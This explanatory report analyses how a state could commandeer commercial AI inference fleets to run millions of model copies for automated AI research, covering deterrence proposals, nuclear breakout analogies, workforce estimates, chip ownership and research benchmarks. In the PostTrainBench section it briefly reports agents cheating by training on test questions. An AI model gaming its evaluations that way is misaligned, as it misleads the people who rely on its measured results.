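# AI breakout without a new training run: using existing models at scale for automated AI research

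## What breakout without a new training run means

Breakout without a new training run is a hypothetical way for a state to gain a dangerous lead in artificial intelligence using models it already has. The government would take over chips in commercial data centers that normally run AI models for paying customers, and use them to run very many copies of the same models for AI research, producing training material and long reasoning about hard problems. This matters because under some proposals for keeping the peace between AI powers, states would tolerate commercial AI and threaten a response only to projects that could upset the balance of power. A rival that watches for the next giant training run might notice such a breakout late, or miss it. There is no public evidence that any state has tried this.

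### Training, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, with a number attached to each connection between them. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, the model processes very large amounts of data, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A computation that changes the weights is a training run. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and the chips, data and staff for such a project cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

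Post-training then trains the same model further, usually with far less computation, to teach it skills such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem before answering. Inference is the use of the finished model, which reads text and writes one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time without changing its weights. A company's or country's inference fleet is all the chips it uses to run models for customers. Once a company has trained a model, it can load the same weights onto as many groups of chips as it has and run many copies at once.

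*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI development, divides a lab's computing power among research to make models stronger, research to make them safer, and service to customers. The chips that serve customers can also be used for research, because AI models can now do AI research themselves. Running a model on a customer's spreadsheet is the same kind of computation as running it on a problem in AI research.

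Governments and the people who draft agreements for them have focused on large training runs because these runs are slow, expensive, and need a lot of hardware, and because for years they produced most of the gains in capability. Some laws apply only above a set amount of training computation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that rivals can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI.

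*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cap the number of arithmetic operations used in training, check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them, and preserve access to current AI applications. It also contains a separate legal ban on dangerous AI research. This ban is needed because a cap on training does not stop anyone from using existing models to do AI research.

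Milder proposals have the same problem. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggested that if some kinds of automated AI research cross a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing power from them to safety work, or to inference and new applications. But automated AI research consists largely of inference. An inspector who could tell only which chips were training models and which were running them would classify the chips doing this research as harmless.

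Monitoring large training runs is also becoming somewhat less useful, even when no one tries to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to deter destabilizing AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in March 2025. Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every cognitive task. A state with sole control of it might develop new weapons, including some that undo nuclear deterrence, faster than anyone could counter them. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would behave well, so they would have a strong motive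 to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

Rivals would also have the means to disrupt such a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI labs is lax, and that a powerful state could block supply chains for months or years. If every power expects its own project to be disrupted in these ways, racing for dominance no longer looks worthwhile.

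MAIM is a proposal combined with a claim about the incentives that states face. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that its minimal forms need no treaty, because intelligence services already spy on rival AI programs and cyber commands already have reason to prepare attacks on them. They also recommend a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, talks about red lines (the activities that would trigger a response), and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

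The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it works differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which holds as long as the victim of an attack can still strike back. MAIM relies instead on the threat of preemption, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Sabotage comes too late once the rival has the capability, so deterrence depends on how early the other side notices.

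Critics doubt both that the threat is credible and that states would notice a rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a critic from the research organization RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than its inventors acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the scheme in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, one of which is a clearly communicated red line. Where to draw that line is still disputed.

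The objection about observation is strongest for a breakout with existing models. Hendrycks and Khoja can reasonably answer that sabotage need not mean bombing hundreds of sites, since their escalation ladder includes less extreme steps. But they have a weaker answer if the rival cannot tell a research program from a busy commercial service.

### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Arms controllers have long had a measure of how much time a preemptive threat has to work with. Breakout time, in the definition that the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* gives, is the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. That means about 27 kilograms of uranium, enriched until more than 90 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235. (The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) uses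 25 kilograms.)

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers made the term "breakout time" famous. Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The United States wanted at least a year, which the Washington Institute said at the time would leave room to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action. To reach a year, the negotiators limited the inputs. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and could keep no more than the equivalent of 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67 percent enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) puts the resulting breakout time at a minimum of one year, for at least ten years, at Iran's declared facilities.

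A rival's warning time starts only when inspectors discover the violation. If discovery takes four months, the rival has eight months of that year left.

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the American estimate had dropped to "probably less than one week".

Parts of this history apply well to AI. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, so a stockpile can need little more work even when its purity is far below weapons grade. A commercial AI model resembles such a stockpile because its owner has already carried out the largest computation, openly and for ordinary business reasons. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran's breakout time would still have been less than a year if it had gone back to the 2015 limits,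 because it had since learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Similarly, a state that ends an AI research program under pressure keeps whatever methods it learned from the program.

The comparison with nuclear breakout fails because AI breakout is harder to measure than uranium enrichment. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had and how pure it was, and a decade of their reports had established what a first-generation centrifuge could do. The United States reportedly kept a set of the same machines to test its assumptions. Even then, estimates of Iran's breakout time in June 2020 ranged from three to six months, partly because its advanced centrifuges had no comparable record.

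Research progress has no unit of this kind. Nobody knows how many discoveries separate a current model from a destabilizing one, or whether a month's work by a million copies would yield most of them or none. Specialists disagree even about whether progress has sped up recently. The Institute for Progress noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent models on a new, steeper trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI found no recent speedup. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from outside, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without any external sign, since they use their newest systems internally first. An AI breakout time is therefore a wide range that depends on assumptions about how research works, unlike the Iranian estimate, which was based mostly on counts of centrifuges and kilograms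 of uranium.

### The route and its two cases

A government would begin by ordering AI companies to ration or cut off their customers' access and give the freed chips to a research program. The program could start work without a new data center or a new model.

The program would then run the copies as researchers. Some would propose ideas, others would write code for experiments, and others would read the results and decide what to try next. Some of the hardware would have to run the experiments, because most ideas in AI need to be tested before anyone can trust them.

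Finally, the program would apply what the copies had found, such as faster code for running the models, better ways of organizing teams of them, better training data, and better training methods. Chan and colleagues describe a loop that could follow, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems that enlarge the workforce further. Software gains suit this loop because a developer can use them almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop sharply accelerated AI progress through software advances alone, it would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider this possible, based on preliminary and mixed evidence.

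They list the length of training runs as one of the brakes. In the full loop, each generation of models builds the next, which takes months and uses the kind of computation that a rival is watching for. How far the route can go without that step depends on what "without a new training run" allows, and the phrase can be read in two ways.

In the unchanged-weights case, nobody trains anything. The copies can still improve the code that runs them, which makes them faster and lets more of them run at once. They can also build better tools, divide the work better and spend longer on each problem. But the loop is incomplete, because whatever they discover about training stronger models goes unused and their own weights stay the same. The advantage is that rivals have no training run of any size to detect.

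In the small-update case, the program improves its models through post-training that is too small to count as a large training run. This partly restores the missing feedback loop, because the models doing the research can themselves get better. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model this way, and add that nobody knows how far it can go. The program also becomes harder to hide, since some of its chips now change weights and an inspector could in principle detect this. A long series of small updates can add up to as much computation as one large run, and whether it still counts as small depends on how the limit was defined.

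Much of the confusion in arguments about this route comes from switching between these readings. Evidence that post-training makes a model much better at research supports the small-update case but not the unchanged-weights case, which has to rest on what present models can do with more copies, more time and better organization.

### What counts as destabilizing

The end point of a breakout is ambiguous too. The destabilizing capability can be fully automated AI research itself. Hendrycks and Khoja take this view when they argue that disruption would clearly be justified once a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state was engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy, rather than assisting human researchers as AI does today. On their reading, a state has broken out as soon as its fleet does AI research without people, even if it has produced nothing of military use yet.

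The phrase can also refer to the strategic abilities that such research might produce. The most extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss in *Against racing to AGI* as a lead large enough for complete world domination. They question whether winning an AI race would bring one. A much smaller advantage would be enough to upset a balance of power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one in a single field, such as cyberspace.

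The nuclear case has a similar gap between material and weapon. Breakout time covers only producing the uranium, and building a usable bomb takes longer. Former American officials spoke of about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and two years for the bomb. The Arms Control Association observes that treating breakout time as the time needed to build a bomb makes the danger look more immediate than it is. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A fleet that can do research by itself still has to produce something, and new weapons need factories, materials and physical tests that software cannot speed up much. The gap could be short for cyberattacks, because the product is software.

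Nobody can build a uranium bomb before making the material for it, but AI capabilities have no guaranteed order. Chan and colleagues think that systems could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as cyber operations, long before they do so in general. A state might then acquire a strategic ability that its rivals cannot accept while people still direct its AI research. A red line that mentions only full automation would not cover this case.

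## How an inference fleet becomes a research workforce

If a state turned its commercial AI fleet over to research, the headcount of the resulting workforce would be the number of tokens the fleet can generate in a day divided by the number needed for one researcher's daily work.

### The headcount

Chan and colleagues do this calculation for a single company. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (ten trillion) a day. They base their token count for a researcher's day on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens (500,000) in runs of up to eight hours.

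10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The result is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens needed per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The result depends on the assumption that models as good as expert researchers will need no more computation to run than today's models. If an expert-level model needed ten times as much computation for each token, the workforce would be a tenth of the size. The assumption matters less in the unchanged-weights case, because the program would be running today's models. The uncertainty in that case is whether those models can do an expert's work. In the small-update case, post-training does not change the model's size, so each token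 takes about as much computation as before, but a model that has learned to reason for longer uses more tokens per task.

The method comes from Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla, who published it at Epoch AI in October 2025 and got a smaller number. They estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. First, they put the company's inference fleet at the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that makes roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Second, they multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gives 20 trillion. Their combined median was 19 trillion.

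They also estimated the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which is about 240,000 tokens and would make OpenAI's fleet equal to 80 million workers. The second uses GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take a person an hour, typically between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate over an eight-hour day, the fleet would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches produced a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that AI can already do.

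The figure from software tasks is the better guide to research because it measures how many tokens a model uses on a task of known length. The RE-Bench average measures how much models wrote in runs of up to eight hours, which may be less than they would need to match a person's day of work. Newer agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) also use more tokens. According to *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a set of charts from the Chinese news site 观察者网, a coding agent that runs all day can use 7 million tokens. A tenfold increase in tokens per task is therefore a realistic case to test.

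The program would also need chips to test its ideas. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how AI companies use computing power on experiments of various sizes before the final run. Nobody knows what share of its chips a fleet of automated researchers should reserve for experiments, but assuming half is a simple way to see how much the reserve matters.

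| Case | Tokens a day for research | Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' central estimate | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Ten times more tokens per task | 10 trillion | 5 million | 2 million |
| Half the fleet reserved for experiments | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Both changes | 5 trillion | 5 million | 1 million |

Even the figure in the last row is about a hundred times the combined staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

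Other methods give numbers in the low millions. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 does one hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, a chip running around the clock would do the work of six people on eight-hour days. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It allows each worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, nearly six times the RE-Bench rate, and one of its methods starts from what customers pay for AI services. Revenue is a poor measure of how much work a government could get from the same chips, so the blog's total is probably too low for this purpose.

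Epoch AI's hardware research page, *AI chips*, reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's fleet also grew 4.6-fold, the figure in the table's most pessimistic row would rise from 1 million to between 4 and 5 million.

### How copies differ from people

The figure of 20 million researchers measures daily output in researcher-days, not the number of copies running at once. A researcher-day is 500,000 tokens, which a copy writes in under an hour and a half at 100 tokens a second, the pace that the blog's monthly allowance implies. Running around the clock, a copy can do this about 17 times a day, so about 1.2 million copies would match the 20 million researchers.

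This mostly helps the program, because fewer, faster workers suit problems in which each step depends on the one before. But copies, like people, have to wait for experiments to finish, so the extra speed helps little if experiments take up most of the day.

Because all copies share the same weights, the program does not need to recruit or train researchers. The copies also share blind spots, and those that start from the same question are likely to propose many of the same ideas. A program could reduce this overlap by giving copies different material to read or by mixing models from several companies. Still, Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

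A lesson that one copy learns also doesn't reach the others automatically. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could acquire missing skills very quickly if they learned from their work and shared the results. In the small-update case, the program could train the lessons into the weights and load the new version everywhere. With unchanged weights, copies have to write down their findings, and others have to read them again in each new session, because a copy retains nothing after its session ends.

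All this reading takes up memory. While a model works, its chip stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that long conversations put pressure on a chip's fastest memory, and that operators then have to move part of the cache to slower memory. A chip that can serve many short chats at once can therefore hold far fewer long research sessions. Epoch AI adds that memory speed is usually the bottleneck with long texts, which leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A fleet that generates ten trillion tokens a day for customers would probably generate fewer in research sessions with long histories. None of the headcounts above corrects for this in detail.

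### Who owns the chips

Inference takes about 40 to 50 percent of computing power at the two American labs with published figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference. Press reports used by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for research and development and about $2.7 billion for inference, so inference made up roughly 40 percent of the total.

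This split is convenient for a breakout. A government that took over the chips OpenAI uses to serve customers could run the experiments on the half of the company's computing used for research, so it would not have to reserve any of the inference fleet for them.

Analysts compare chip stocks in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's peak speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If all five devoted about half to inference, they used about 3 million in total to serve customers.

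That was a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The five labs together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran the systems that choose posts and ads for social media users, served smaller AI companies, or ran models that anyone can download. A government that took those chips as well could build a workforce several times larger than the labs' own fleets would allow.

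The United States has far more computing power to redirect than China. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, those shares come to about 14 million and 2 million. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, which Epoch AI estimates at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Chinese production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

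Daily token counts give the opposite impression. China's National Data Administration counted just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, 100 trillion at the end of that year and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to a Fujian provincial government page (2026). By June the official count had reached 175 trillion, and a broader one 500 trillion, according to 观察者网. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast for the year that averages 274 trillion a day, between those two counts. American figures come from individual companies. In its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google reported about 22 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces it sells to developers. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that the rate was nearly 32 billion by October, which is about 46 trillion a day.

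Chip counts are a safer basis than token counts for estimating how many AI researchers a country could run. Token counts include text that models only read, which takes much less compute than text they write, and they give a small model's token the same weight as a large one's. Dividing China's 500 trillion tokens by 500,000 per researcher would give it a billion AI researchers, which is absurd for a country with a tenth of the chips. At Milkweed's rate of six workers per chip, China's 2 million H100-equivalents would support about 12 million workers, or 6 million with half the chips set aside for experiments. The same arithmetic gives the United States 84 million and 42 million. The rate is rough, but any error in it changes both countries' estimates by the same proportion, so the ratio between them depends only on the chips.

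### What a government could order

In the United States, the obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to put defense contracts ahead of their other business. The government would pay for the computing, and the companies would keep running their own data centers. But most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and lawyers could dispute whether a law written with steel and aircraft in mind lets a president push aside nearly all of an AI company's customers. Seizing the data centers outright would be harder still. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

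The government would need to order only a few companies to take part. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of it is outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. An order to a cloud company would therefore secure the chips, but the government would also need the lab's cooperation, because the lab controls the weights and employs the people who know how to run them.

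China's formal powers are broader. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows governments from the county level up to requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once the leadership has ordered a mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work even without a declaration. A Chinese company would also find it hard to refuse an informal instruction from the Communist Party, so the government might never need to use these laws.

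China is also building platforms that could help carry out such an instruction. *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026), an article from the Korean service of the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guangdong province and the city of Hefei have set up platforms that connect computing power, models and applications, and match supply with demand across regions and companies. Their purpose is commercial, and the article describes no power to compel anyone. But a platform that already sends work to spare chips could also send them research.

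Most of the computing capacity a Chinese program would want belongs to private firms, not the state. China Telecom, one of the big state-owned carriers, handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, its chairman told a conference (杨, 2026, *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*). That is about 4 trillion a day, or roughly 2 percent of the national count that officials had published for June. Chinese companies also rent some of the capacity abroad, which American export rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Beijing has no authority over those data centers, and Washington could order their owners to cut the service off.

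### Who would lose service, and how long the switch would take

A complete takeover would affect people almost everywhere. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and Rijo reports that Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users. Google says that nearly 90 percent of the hundred largest American companies use Gemini Enterprise. Software products built on a lab's models would stop working properly the same day, as would the coding agents that many companies now rely on.

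A government would more likely ration access. It could start by restricting free users, video generation and other entertainment, then lower the limits for paying customers, and leave hospitals, banks and its own agencies until last. It might not have to cut anyone off at first, because operators keep spare capacity for busy hours. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that commercial services use only half of their capacity on average. Research jobs could run in the quiet hours, which would also avoid the most obvious warning sign, a sudden loss of service. If the blog's assumption holds, the spare half would support as many researchers as taking over half the fleet.

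There is little public evidence on timing, so any timetable has to be inferred from how these systems work. The first steps are quick. The chips in an inference fleet already have the model loaded, and the operator's software already decides which requests they handle. Within hours of an order, engineers could change the settings to turn customers away and send research tasks instead. The labs also already use research agents daily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

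Putting a million copies to useful work would take longer. Someone would have to break the research program into tasks, give the copies access to code and experiment chips, and build a system to sort their results, because no human staff could read them all. A lab that already runs thousands of agents might set up a crude version of this in days and a good one in weeks.

Moving into data centers that do other work adds further delay. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon already sell access to the leading labs' models from their own machines, so some of the extra chips have the right software. Elsewhere, engineers would have to copy the weights over, which takes hours, and adapt the code to a different make of chip, which could take weeks if the lab has never used it. A lab may also be able to rent an entire data center from a competitor. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed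 to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

New hardware takes longer to put to use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months after receiving a chip to start earning income from it. By late 2025, it had cut this to weeks.

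## How well current models do AI research

Millions of copies of a model would help a breakout only if the model can do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, cover only the programming involved in these stages. There is less evidence about how well models choose ideas, and it is less favorable to them.

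### Tasks that a computer can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's programming and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

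A model that fails at half its tasks can still be useful when many copies run at once, if a computer can check their answers. The program running the copies can give each task to several of them and keep a solution that passes.

METR's exact figures are less certain than its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But people differ widely in how fast they work, and an error as large as that spread would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the newest horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

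Models do worse on the tasks that come up inside a lab. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's newsletter article *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a stricter standard and compares 80 percent horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. He calculates that horizons estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

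Some of this gap may have nothing to do with ability. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible for any agent. But the staff of a breakout program would assign the same messy tasks, so the companies' own figures are the better guide to what the program's model copies could do unattended.

Performance also varies greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software. That failure rate would hold back a program that leaves model weights unchanged, because better inference software is one of the few improvements it can use. Chan and colleagues say that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

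The small-update case depends on skill at post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by giving each agent a small language model that had received no post-training, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own post-trained versions. Agents did better when the goal was narrow. One raised a small Google model's score on a test of using software tools to 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. These agents used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

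### Choosing what to test

A researcher who picks the right experiments gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, kept the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a language model, and each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each task under the same conditions.

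Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the same score with less than half the chip time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore recently become much quicker at reaching a good answer, which would help a breakout program because it would have a fixed number of chips for experiments. But the slower trend is the relevant one if the program needs better ideas than people have had so far.

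Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions to look for inventions. The more efficient runs mostly combined published methods, and some altered one. None of the 540 solutions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for an invention. TasteVal therefore leaves open whether models can invent a new kind of model or training method, though it shows that they can beat experts without doing so.

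The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. The strongest experts measured this variation first and then ignored any single gain smaller than it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a program the size of a national inference fleet, this would produce many false discoveries, and identifying them would occupy chips that the program needs for new experiments.

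In all these runs the model had a clear score to aim at, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. That comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the score as they worked, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

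Models' ability to judge which problems deserve attention is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human experts. The experienced researchers may themselves be wrong about which proposals are promising. When an experiment can settle which idea works, models sometimes predict the result more accurately than experts do, according to Chan and colleagues.

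METR's November tests also covered judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both findings can be true only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Either way, models are getting better at judgment, though they started from a low level.

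A likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, which requires a quick and reliable way to recognize success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the faster progress of recent reasoning models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers.

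### What the companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. This is a poor measure of AI's contribution to research, because a model can write a lot of code to carry out one person's idea. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

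OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

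OpenAI also reported that its agents did about three days of work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The Rundown AI points out that this figure counts only running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

Researchers vary widely in how much they use agents. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day by November. Some people therefore already direct far more agents than most of their colleagues do, which suggests that the typical researcher could supervise more.

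These figures don't measure whether AI progress itself has sped up. METR had access to internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On those numbers, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

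Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Published summaries also disagree about the period of comparison. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the previous twelve months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025.

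Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up much higher, at about 12 times. Cotra considers this compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. But people do not judge their own productivity very reliably, and the staff gave these estimates informally.

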